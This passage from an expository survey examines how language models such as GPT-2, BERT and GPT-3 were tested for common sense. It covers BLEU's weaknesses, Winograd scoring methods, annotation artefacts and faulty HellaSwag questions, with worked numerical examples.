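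ComVE has three reference reasons for the elephant statement: "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge", "A fridge is much smaller than an elephant" and "Most of the fridges aren't large enough to contain an elephant". Here is how two invented answers would score against them:

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elephant is much smaller than a fridge | 8/8 | 7/7 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 76 |
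| No fridge has room for an animal that size | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The first answer gets the facts backwards but reuses phrases from the references. The second gives a good reason in different words. In practice, BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test before combining them, so a single zero lowers the score less than it does here. But a correct answer in unexpected words still adds very little to the score.

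Copying the statement works for a similar reason. Any explanation of why an elephant doesn't belong in a fridge will probably mention an elephant and a fridge, so the statement shares many words with the reference explanations even though it explains nothing.

In ComVE, very low BLEU scores went with poor human ratings, but among the reasonably good systems a higher BLEU score meant very little. All six entries with BLEU scores below 7 got human ratings of 1.05 or less, while ten of the other eleven got between 1.74 and 2.10. The exception was the entry that apparently consisted of copied statements. The entry with the highest BLEU score, 22.4, tied for fourth in the human ratings, at 1.84, and the one that people rated highest was eighth on BLEU, at 15.7.

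Jon, Fajcik and colleagues (2020), whose team came first on BLEU, reached much the same conclusion about their own systems in *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*. They report that their second-best system by BLEU was a translation model that had mostly learned to copy the statement or negate it. When they rated the output of four systems by hand, GPT-2 came second instead. They proposed grading written reasons with the model they had trained to pick reasons, and found that its scores agreed well with their manual ranking.

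### Answering without options

Huang and colleagues also used Cosmos QA, the test about paragraphs from personal blogs, without its answer options and had the smallest GPT-2 write an answer to each question. They tested the pretrained model before and after fine-tuning it on Cosmos QA's paragraphs, questions and correct answers.

For 200 question sets, three crowd workers marked which of four generated answers were plausible. An answer counted as correct only if all three accepted it. The acceptance rate was 11% for the pretrained model and 29% for the fine-tuned one.

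In one paragraph, a blogger enjoys a chat with friends so much that she doesn't get to bed until 7 a.m., and then has a headache. The question is what might have happened without the chat. A person answered, "She would go to bed and sleep better." The pretrained model wrote about waking her up early, "just in time to get her back to sleep". The fine-tuned model answered that she would have got up early and spent the night in bed, which is clumsy but was counted as correct.

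The pretrained answer reads more like another line of the blog than a reply to the question. Some of the improvement from 11% to 29% may therefore have come from learning what an answer looks like rather than from better common sense. Requiring all three workers to agree also lowers both figures. If each worker independently recognised a good answer 90% of the time, all three would accept it 73% of the time.

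On the multiple-choice version, GPT picked the right answer 54.4% of the time after fine-tuning. This score can't be compared directly with the 29%, because guessing rarely works without answer options.

### Reasons that help another model answer

A written reason can also be useful as an input. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected human reasons for the answers in CommonsenseQA, a dataset they named CoS-E, and used them to build a system called CAGE. It works as follows:

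1. Crowd workers see a question with its options and the correct answer, and write why that answer is the best one. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the answer is "have fun". The reason is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."
2. GPT trains on these reasons. It gets the question and the options, but not the correct answer, followed by the words "commonsense says", and learns to write the reason.
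3. BERT receives the question, GPT's reason and the options, and picks an answer.

CAGE scored 64.7% on the first version of CommonsenseQA, which had three options per question. This was about 10 points above the previous best of 54.8%. That earlier score came from GPT alone, but CAGE used BERT to choose the answer, so BERT alone is a fairer comparison. On the validation questions, which are separate from the final test, generated reasons raised BERT's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%.

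The benefit disappeared on the harder version with five options, where CAGE scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% that BERT scored without any reasons. BERT scored a little higher, 58.2%, when it was trained with the human reasons but given none during the test.

Rajani and colleagues also gave BERT the human-written reasons during the test, which raised its validation accuracy to 89.8% on the three-option version. They treat this as an upper limit rather than a fair result, because the people who wrote the reasons knew the answers, and 58% of the reasons contained the correct answer.

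BERT's accuracy depended on the content of the reasons, falling from 60% to 30% when the team rewrote 50 of them to be misleading. The generated reasons scored only 4.1 on BLEU against the human ones, so that metric would have given little sign that they were useful.

But a useful reason need not be the one the model acted on. In CAGE, GPT writes the reason before BERT chooses an answer, so the text can influence BERT's choice but can't describe how BERT made it. BERT's choice sometimes contradicts the reason. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place for linens. The correct answer was "dresser drawers", but BERT chose another option.

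The team also gave GPT the answer and then had it write a reason, which they call rationalization. Crowd workers who saw only the reason could guess the answer 42% of the time, the same rate as for reasons GPT wrote without knowing the answer. The two kinds of text were often nearly identical, so a reader had little chance of telling whether GPT knew the answer when it wrote a reason.

### Language models as graders

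*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that benchmarks with open-ended answers now use language models as judges, because BLEU and similar measures capture only surface overlap. This change can greatly affect the result. On CommonGen's original leaderboard, which the USC INK Lab ran, the best SPICE score by June 2022 was 34.6, far below the human score of 52.4. A later leaderboard asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between each model's sentence and a human one. Two versions of GPT-4 won or tied about half the time, which suggests that they wrote roughly as well as people. However, one of the two was a release of GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge was partly grading its own writing.

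Researchers still use this kind of comparison. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4o chooses the sentence that describes the more natural and common scene. A newer version of the task, in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025), requires the words to appear in a set order, so it also tests whether a model follows instructions.

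*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 "why" questions about real people, places and events. One asks why Katarina Barley, a German politician, wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK. The test accepts several answers, including that she is also a British citizen. GPT-4o judges whether a reply is logically equivalent to any of them.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with about 68% correct, and GPT-5.1 got 57% to 60%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest BLEU score of all the models but was right only 44% to 46% of the time, so even with newer models, a high overlap score doesn't mean the answers are correct. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The questions require facts about particular people and events, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a lack of common sense.

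*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 everyday requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, the model must identify the impossibility and not produce a plan that ignores it.

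The best of the 12 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. In some failures, the model mentioned the problem and then went along with the request. When the team asked about such cases without the original task, the models could often supply the relevant common sense. A multiple-choice question about slotted spoons might well have missed this failure, since its options would have shown the model what to consider.

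## What GPT-2 and its contemporaries got wrong

Tests of GPT-2's common sense in 2019 and 2020 produced quite different results. On the same 273 Winograd questions, one team found it only slightly better than guessing, while OpenAI's own result was about halfway between guessing and human accuracy. None of these results describe current models.

### Seven tasks as sentence scoring

Zhou and colleagues converted seven tasks to sentence scoring and used them to test GPT, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which was trained to predict the words of a text in varying orders. None of the models had been trained on the seven tasks.

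Three of the tasks were the Winograd questions, SWAG and HellaSwag. Two more came from an earlier version of ComVE. In one, the model had to identify which of two statements makes sense, and in the other, why a nonsensical statement is wrong. For the conjunction task, the team replaced the conjunction in 189 Winograd sentences. In one pair, a subway train comes into the station and the speaker can't hear an announcement. The sensible version joins the two clauses with "but", and the altered version uses "before".

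The argument task gives a reason and a claim, and the model has to pick the assumption that connects them. In one example, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. Some words in the original questions hinted at the answer, so the team also used a version with added negations that weaken those clues.

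These are the scores, in percent, for GPT, the 345M version of GPT-2 and the large versions of the other models:

| Task | Chance | GPT | GPT-2 | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 50.0 | 83.1 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Sensible statement | 50.0 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 58.3 | 79.2 | 99.1 |
| Winograd | 50.0 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 69.3 | 92.0 |
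| SWAG | 25.0 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 88.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 26.1 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 94.5 |
| Reason for nonsense | 33.3 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 39.4 | 51.2 | 97.5 |
| Arguments, original | 50.0 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 90.9 |
| Arguments, altered | 50.0 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| **Average** | **41.6** | **53.7** | **56.4** | **59.5** | **59.6** | **67.0** | **94.5** |

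On average, GPT-2 closed a little over a quarter of the gap between chance and human accuracy. It did best on conjunctions, where it closed more than three quarters of the gap. That task may be easier than it looks, since the wrong conjunction often makes a sentence read awkwardly, and a model can learn to recognize this from ordinary usage.

The HellaSwag score probably understates GPT-2's ability. GPT generated the test's wrong endings, so it gives them high probabilities, and it scored barely above chance. GPT-2 is a scaled-up version of GPT and presumably shares some of this disadvantage. The argument questions don't have this problem, and GPT-2 still scored slightly below chance on the original questions and slightly above it on the altered ones.

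### More steps, lower accuracy

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models do worse when a conclusion takes more steps to reach. They took 100 random examples from each test set, and two annotators counted the logical operations in each. In one example, a writer says comments add a lot to an article and looks forward to reading them, but finds them a constant distraction from work and concludes that comment sections have failed. This counts as three steps, two to combine the premises and one to draw the conclusion.

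Accuracy generally fell as the average number of steps in a task rose, but SWAG and HellaSwag didn't fit the trend. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were better at reasoning about the order of events, which both tests involve.

But the trend is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning steps, because it comes from comparing whole tasks, which also differ in subject, length and how their wrong answers were written. For example, the argument questions concern social controversies, while the sense-making statements are about fridges and money. Comparing one-step and three-step questions from the same task would have been more informative.

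### Pairs in which the answer should flip

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a model changes its answer when it should. They altered existing questions by hand, making 75 new ones with each of four methods: adding words, deleting words, replacing words, and swapping two words. In one original question, the choice is whether people "usually" or "hardly" like wealth. Replacing "like" with "hate" changes the right answer from "usually" to "hardly".

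A model counts as consistent on a pair if it gets both questions right or both wrong. Random guessing would be consistent half the time. GPT-2 was consistent on 24% of the pairs with added, deleted or replaced words, and on 51% of those with swapped words. RoBERTa, the best model overall, was consistent on 29% of pairs with added words, 33% with deleted words, 44% with replaced words and 55% with swapped words.

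A score far below 50% can't come from random guessing. A model that gets exactly one question of a pair right has given the same answer to both, even though the correct answer changed. GPT-2 did this on about three quarters of the pairs that didn't involve swapped words. A model would behave this way if, for example, it gave "usually" a higher probability than "hardly" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Ordinary accuracy hides the problem because each such pair adds one right answer and one wrong one.

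Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models' common sense may be only superficial. Their results show that small changes in meaning often left the models' answers unchanged, but it is less clear that a lack of everyday knowledge was the cause. To choose between "usually hate" and "hardly hate", a model also has to handle "hardly", which works much like a negation. The Winograd results suggest that the scoring method may have contributed to the errors too.

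### Why GPT-2 has several Winograd scores

OpenAI reported that GPT-2 scored 70.70% on the Winograd questions. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for eight-word sequences from the questions and found only one question in a context that gave away the answer, so memorised answers can explain very little of GPT-2's score.

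OpenAI's figure differs from Zhou and colleagues' 56.9% partly because it is for the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and partly because of the scoring method. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), which set the previous record, compared two ways of scoring a sentence after replacing the pronoun with each noun. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, while partial scoring uses only the probability of the words after the inserted noun, given everything before them.

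Here is how the two methods can disagree about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase. The probabilities are invented, and the first part of the sentence drops out because it is the same for both nouns:

| Ending | Noun inserted | Probability of noun | Probability of ending | Full score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is too big | trophy | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.020 |
| is too big | suitcase | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.0030 | 0.010 |
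| is too small | trophy | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| is too small | suitcase | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.0045 | 0.015 |

Full scoring selects the suitcase both times because this model assigns the word "suitcase" a higher probability before the sentence reaches "too big" or "too small". Partial scoring leaves out the noun's probability and gets both questions right. Trinh and Le examined questions that only partial scoring got right and found that the errors in full scoring came mainly from the probability of the inserted noun.

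*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018), updated after GPT-2 came out, tested two sizes of the model with both methods. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) did the same. OpenAI originally labelled the 774M model 762M.

| GPT-2 version | Full scoring | Partial scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 117M | 51.2% (Zhou), 52.7% (Zhang), 55.7% (Trichelair) | 53.5% (Zhang), 61.5% (Trichelair) |
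| 345M | 56.9% (Zhou) | not reported |
| 774M | 59.3% (Zhang), 64.5% (Trichelair) | 69.2% (both) |
| 1.5 billion | shown only in a graph | 70.7% (Radford) |

Taken alone, the scores in the top left of this table suggest that GPT-2 was guessing, while those in the bottom right show a clear but limited ability. Even with the same model and method, results can differ by eight points, as the two partial scores for the 117M version do. Differences in implementation must account for some of this, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* also warns that input and output formats affect scores. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) reports two more scores for GPT-2, 53% with full scoring and 59% with partial scoring.

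Partial scoring is a reasonable choice because the word that decides the answer comes after the noun in most of the questions. But the Winograd set has no separate questions for choosing a method, so a team that tries both methods and reports the better result will somewhat overstate its model's ability.

Trichelair and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 relied on the names themselves. They swapped the two parties in the 131 questions where the sentence would still make sense, so that "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" became "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma". The swap also reverses the right answer, but with full scoring the 117M model changed its answer only 27% of the time, much like the models in Zhou and colleagues' pairs. With partial scoring, the 117M model changed its answer 49% of the time and the 774M model 63%. Zhou and colleagues used full scoring, which may explain some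 of the inconsistency they found.

Even the 774M model with partial scoring depended heavily on word association. It answered 91.9% of questions correctly when one noun was clearly more closely associated with the rest of the sentence, as "building" is with "famous", but only 65.7% of the others, which made up 86.5% of the test. That lower score is still well above chance, so association can't explain all its correct answers.

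### Right answers without the reasons

A model can choose the right noun without identifying why it is right. Zhang and colleagues collected reasons for the answers to all the Winograd questions, some from people and some from GPT-2, and had crowd workers judge whether each was plausible. They then tested whether models could separate the 1,270 good reasons from the 1,595 bad ones. Always answering "bad" would score 55.7%.

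The 774M version of GPT-2 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly but scored 55.8% on the reasons. A version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande did much better on the questions, at 87.6%, but only slightly better on the reasons, at 58.2%.

The test put GPT-2 at a disadvantage because GPT-2 had generated many of the bad reasons itself, and a model tends to give its own text a high probability. Zhang and colleagues also used a crude method, applying a single probability cutoff to all the questions, although a sentence can be improbable just because it contains rare words. After training on some of the judged reasons, GPT-2 reached about 76%, so it could learn to tell many good reasons from bad ones.

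GPT-2's reasons were mostly poor. In one question, Bob paid for Charlie's college education and "he" is very grateful. GPT-2 was given the correct answer, Charlie, but explained it with "he's the one who's given him the money to do so", which describes Bob.

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* concluded in 2020 that even systems that answered about 90% of the Winograd questions correctly had not demonstrated common sense. It cited the incoherent text that GPT-2 often produced.

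### Marcus's prompts

The examples came from Gary Marcus's essay in The Gradient. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when he described adding one to two, and a total of 24 cookies when he described putting one on each of four plates. Facebook's chief AI scientist dismissed such errors as a quirk of numbers, so Marcus tried prompts about individual animals and objects. He reported that GPT-2 failed on those more often than not and also had trouble with locations.

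Some of his examples suggest that GPT-2 had learned common pairings of words rather than a general rule. It continued "I grew up in Rome" by making the speaker fluent in Italian, and "I grew up in Rio de Janeiro" by making the speaker fluent in Portuguese. When he tried five places he expected to be rarer in the training text, only one answer fitted. GPT-2 wrote that someone from Mykonos spoke Creole and someone from Hamburg spoke English.

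Marcus also mentions that GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark. The essay doesn't give the number of questions, the size of the model or the score expected from guessing, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Marcus concludes that "prediction does not equal understanding". He was responding to a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus argues that prediction is only one part of comprehension. People understand sentences they would never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. To understand the trophy sentence, a reader has to keep track of the objects on the table, not just expect a number to come next.

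GPT-2's mistakes can't settle this disagreement, which is about what would happen as prediction improved. Sutskever was talking about perfect prediction, and a model that continues the trophy sentence with "five" has predicted badly. Someone who thinks good prediction requires keeping track of objects would expect a poor predictor to fail in this way.

Marcus's examples show that GPT-2 could make commonsense mistakes, but not how often it made them, because he chose a small number of prompts by hand and published continuations produced by random sampling. Random sampling can produce a continuation to which the model assigns a low probability, and Marcus notes that the answers varied wildly between attempts. Given a prompt about a man from Delphi, in Greece, GPT-2 gave his likely language as Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic on different attempts.

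Selecting the best outputs could also make the model look more capable than it was. Marcus points out that The Economist published an "interview" with GPT-2 after discarding four worse answers for every one it printed. OpenAI said that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data.

### Stories that lose the plot

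Mao, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Story Generation by Targeted Common Sense Grounding*, start from a GPT-2 sentence about "a sunny, warm summer night". They suspected that next-word training alone doesn't teach a model to avoid such nonsense, and added a second kind of training based on SWAG. The model had to raise the probability of the right ending relative to the wrong ones. If Score(S) is the average log probability of a sentence, and S₁ is the right one, the training increases this share:

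exp(Score(S₁)) / [exp(Score(S₁)) + exp(Score(S₂)) + …]

For example, the turkey and elephant sentences in the first worked example had scores of −3.09 and −3.52. The turkey sentence's share is 0.0455 / (0.0455 + 0.0296), or 61%, and training would push it towards 100%.

Mao and colleagues took the 117M model, which they had first trained on books, and alternated training on SWAG with ordinary next-word training on stories from Reddit. Accuracy on SWAG rose from 51.4% to 75.3%. On the Story Cloze Test, which the model had not trained on, it rose only from 59.1% to 63.2%, so most of what the model learned was probably specific to SWAG.

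They did not have people rate the stories, because such ratings can be biased and depend on the sampling method. Their examples are mixed. One premise has John and Billy win a beer pong contest and go on to the next level in Vegas. The model's first completion without the extra training was "They would fall", while one of its completions after the training had them moving on to the bars. But in a longer story by the improved model, a character puts his Xbox controller to his ear and asks who is there.

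Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, measured these problems on a larger scale. They gave the smallest GPT-2 the first sentence of a five-sentence story and had it write the rest. In one story, the narrator is on a bus and sees the results of an accident. GPT-2 wrote twice that a woman was trying to get home but the other passengers would not let her go, and never mentioned the accident. After fine-tuning on five-sentence stories, it wrote that the narrator got a flat tire and stopped driving, then drove to the party.

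The pretrained model repeated at least one four-word sequence in 39.2% of its stories, the fine-tuned model did so in 29.4%, and human writers did so in 7.6%. A lack of common sense does not fully explain this repetition. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that sampling from a wider choice of words reduces it. A copy of the model trained only on the short stories also repeated itself less, in 22.9% of its stories, although its text was less fluent.

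The team also tested event order, which is closer to common sense. They compared each human story with four versions, each with two neighbouring sentences swapped, and checked whether the model gave the original the highest probability. The pretrained model did so 44.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 69.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-2 was therefore somewhat sensitive to the order of events, even though it often got the order wrong in its own stories.

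Another test measured whether the pretrained model could distinguish a true relation between two things from a false one. "Car accident causes injury" and "car accident leads to injury" should both be more probable than a version in which the injury causes the accident. The model gave the false version the lowest probability 39.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Guan and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on how frequent the phrases were.

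### What could have caused the failures

Reporting bias, people's habit of leaving the obvious unsaid, was well documented before GPT-2, but Gordon and Van Durme's word counts did not show that it caused any particular mistake by a language model. Guan and colleagues came closer to showing a causal link by training GPT-2 on more than a million plain statements of everyday facts, which they derived from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. The training raised accuracy on the relations test from 48.1% to 67.1%, and annotators more often found the model's stories logical.

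We would expect this if GPT-2 lacked facts that people seldom write down. However, the relations test also came from ConceptNet, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its wording. Reporting bias can't easily explain a narrator who stops driving and then drives to a party, since web text often describes people stopping and driving.

Mao and colleagues blamed the training objective, and their results fit that explanation. But they changed the data along with the objective, so the improvement may have come from SWAG's content. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with BERT is better evidence. The large version of BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap, did better than the similarly sized GPT-2 on six of the eight test sets despite training on less text. This suggests that left-to-right prediction was a disadvantage, at least for scoring finished sentences, though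 it doesn't show that next-word prediction can't produce common sense.

The idea that a model needs to see or touch the world had the least evidence. None of these studies compared a model trained only on text with one also trained on images. Zhang and colleagues found that most models did worst on Winograd questions about space, but this is weak support for the idea. The 774M GPT-2 got 62.5% of those questions right, compared with 75.6% of the questions about objects, but there were only 64 spatial questions, and it did slightly worse still on a miscellaneous group.

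Marcus called it absurd to blame the models' errors on a lack of images. He pointed out that people can understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without seeing a picture. But those readers have seen shoes and babies before, so his example shows only that people can apply what they know to a text without pictures, not that they could learn it all from text.

Small scale was the explanation with the most direct support. Radford and colleagues found that scores on many tasks rose steadily with model size, and that even the largest GPT-2 had not learned all it could from its training text. That model answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly, but this was 5.3 times as many as the smallest version. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the average score rose from 52.0% for the 117M model to 56.4% for the 345M model. More training text alone did not help. The 117M GPT-2 was about the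 same size as GPT and trained on far more text, but its average was slightly lower.

Consistency also rose by one to five points, depending on the kind of altered question. There were 75 pairs of each kind, so the difference is at most four pairs. Trichelair and colleagues found a larger improvement between the 117M and 774M models, which are further apart in size.

GPT-3 provided a stronger test in May 2020, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it scored 88.3% on the Winograd questions, zero-shot and with partial scoring. GPT-3 still learned only by predicting the next word in text, so a high score was possible with that objective and without perception. It had also trained on more text than GPT-2, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of data. On the harder WinoGrande test, it scored 70.2%,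 compared with 94% for people, and researchers later disagreed about whether greater scale would close the remaining gap.

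## What a benchmark score does and does not show

GPT-3's score of 88.3% on the Winograd questions is good evidence of common sense only if a model needs common sense to score that high. Models often don't need it, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. Other flaws lower scores, such as an answer key that marks a sensible answer wrong. Even an accurate score may not predict how well the model will do on other tasks.

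### Clues in the wording

The term "annotation artefact" comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which examined natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise sentence makes a second sentence true, false or neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, and they fell into habits. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false sentence used a negation, saying that she is not taking money for them. The "neither" sentence added a purpose, saying that she sells them to help support her family. A simple classifier could do well on such questions without seeing the premise, by learning which words went with which label.

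In a partial-input test, researchers hide part of the question and check whether a model still beats chance. Niven and Kao (2019) ran one in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They used argument questions that Zhou and colleagues also gave to GPT-2, in which a model picks the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. The best of their 20 training runs of BERT scored 77%, only three points below people with no training in the task. This surprised them because the questions require knowledge that the text doesn't supply. To answer the question about Google, for example, a model has to know that Google is a search engine and how redirecting users relates to monopoly.

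They looked for words that could predict the answer and measured each word's coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of questions in which the word appears in only one of the two assumptions. Productivity is the share of those questions in which the assumption with the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity was 61%. A program that picks the assumption with "not" when only one contains it, and otherwise guesses, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%. On the test questions alone, the same rule would score only about 52%, so BERT must have used other clues.

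Niven and Kao then trained and tested BERT with parts of each question missing:

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and assumptions | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Reason and assumptions | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and assumptions | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Assumptions only | 71.2% | 67.5% |

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" argues that, of BERT's best score of 77%, 71 points come from the assumptions alone, four from clues in the reason, and two from clues in the claim. This sum is unreliable because gains measured separately need not add up, and in the median run BERT did worse when a reason or a claim was added to the assumptions.

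Their other experiment is more convincing. They added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which reverses the right answer. In the copy of the Google question, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, so the previously wrong assumption, that all other search engines redirect to Google, is now right. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helps. On these questions, BERT's best run scored 53%, and its runs averaged 50%.

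Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about understanding arguments. That fairly describes what it learned from the 1,210 training questions, since training on them did little to make it use anything beyond the clues. The conclusion also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that BERT did no better than chance on these questions without training on them. But it doesn't show what BERT would have learned from questions without clues. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on negated copies of the questions, it beat chance, although they attribute this to patterns connecting the words of the claims and assumptions.

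### Whether models depend on the clues

A model that can answer from part of a question may still use the rest when given all of it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on natural language inference questions that a model could answer from partial input, editing the hidden part so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full questions still used the context, even when it went against a strong clue. BERT failed a similar test on the negated arguments, so whether a model uses the context has to be checked for each dataset.

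A partial-input test can also miss a shortcut. In examples from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), "a boy is crying" is false when the premise mentions a camera, apparently because children in photos tend to smile at it. A model that learns to connect "camera" with "crying" can get these questions right without understanding either sentence. The test would not detect this shortcut because it shows the model only the second sentence, which doesn't mention the camera.

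Language models larger than BERT have the same problem. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave them only the answer options, with a few examples in the prompt. In 11 of 12 cases, they scored higher than a program that always picks the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag was also the only dataset in the study in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

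Some of this success may involve real reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what reasoning models wrote when they saw only the options. The models sometimes relied on superficial clues, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false options, and tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, a set of science questions, they guessed the original question in 83% of the cases they answered correctly but in only 9% of those they answered incorrectly. Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge, though not the kind the test is meant to measure. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

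### How the Winograd challenge fell

Language models solved the Winograd challenge within about six months. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, co-written by two of the challenge's creators, reports that a pretrained model scored 72.5% in May 2019. Another scored 89.0% on a related set of questions in June, and a model from Sakaguchi and colleagues scored 90.1% on the standard set in November. The most successful systems were pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tuned on similar pronoun questions. The creators had never intended anyone to train on such questions. They wanted to test programs already said to understand pronouns.

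Several researchers had predicted this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in a February 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques rather than understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, suggested that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5%.

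*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* cites three reasons Elazar and colleagues gave why the progress may have been less than it seemed: lenient evaluation, remaining artefacts such as giveaway word associations, and knowledge leaking in from large training sets. When they corrected for these problems, existing models scored considerably lower. However, they focused on models trained on similar questions, so their results don't explain GPT-3's high zero-shot score.

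Trichelair and colleagues raised a different objection, that with only 273 questions a program can score slightly above chance by luck. The benchmark's creators reply that even 100 questions are plenty to distinguish a program that scores 50% from a person who scores 95%. Both points are correct, since the small size makes it hard to rank similar models, but luck can't explain a score of 90%.

The creators say they confused a task with one way of doing it. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, so the creators assumed a machine would have to do the same. The schemas also cover only part of common sense. Just one involves what people believe about other people's beliefs, and none involves ethical choices.

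A high score doesn't establish that the models had common sense, but none of this proves that they lacked it. The creators' evidence that they lacked it comes mostly from mistakes that other, older systems made on other tasks. Requiring justifications might have helped, as the researcher Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013, but the creators decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade them. They now suspect that leaving them out made the test easier to beat, but that requiring them would only have shifted the argument to how to grade them.

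### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

Davis later surveyed more than a hundred commonsense benchmarks in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023). According to Lian, Sun and colleagues in *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (2025), the problems he found include incorrect questions, unnatural language, and questions that require expert knowledge. His online collection had grown to 157 benchmarks by the time of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, too many for any single audit to cover.

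HellaSwag has had one of the most thorough audits. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine all 10,042 questions in the validation set, the part that most people use for testing. About a third come from video captions and the rest from WikiHow. Claude knew which ending the key marked as correct. These are the shares of questions in which it found each fault:

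| Fault | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical prompt | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Nonsensical prompt | 4.9% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Nonsensical wrong endings | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending as good as the correct one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong ending marked as correct | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Some of these figures are probably too high. If 21.1% of the questions had two equally good endings, people would choose the one marked correct only about half the time on those questions, and their overall score could not be much above 89%. But Zellers and colleagues reported a human score of 95.6%, so people apparently saw differences between the endings that Claude did not detect.

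Chizhov and colleagues attribute the figure of 95.7% for ungrammatical video prompts to GPT, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings, and the prompts came from existing captions. One possible cause is that many of these prompts stop partway through a sentence, which the ending then completes.

This invented question has two of the faults. The prompt is "A man fills a bucket with soapy water and carries it to his car. He". The scores, also invented, are average log probabilities, so the model picks the ending with the score closest to zero.

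| Ending | Score with prompt | Score without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| dips a sponge in the bucket and wipes the door (marked correct) | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| sprays the car with a hose before he starts scrubbing | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| drives the sponge into the water of the street | −4.1 | −4.5 |
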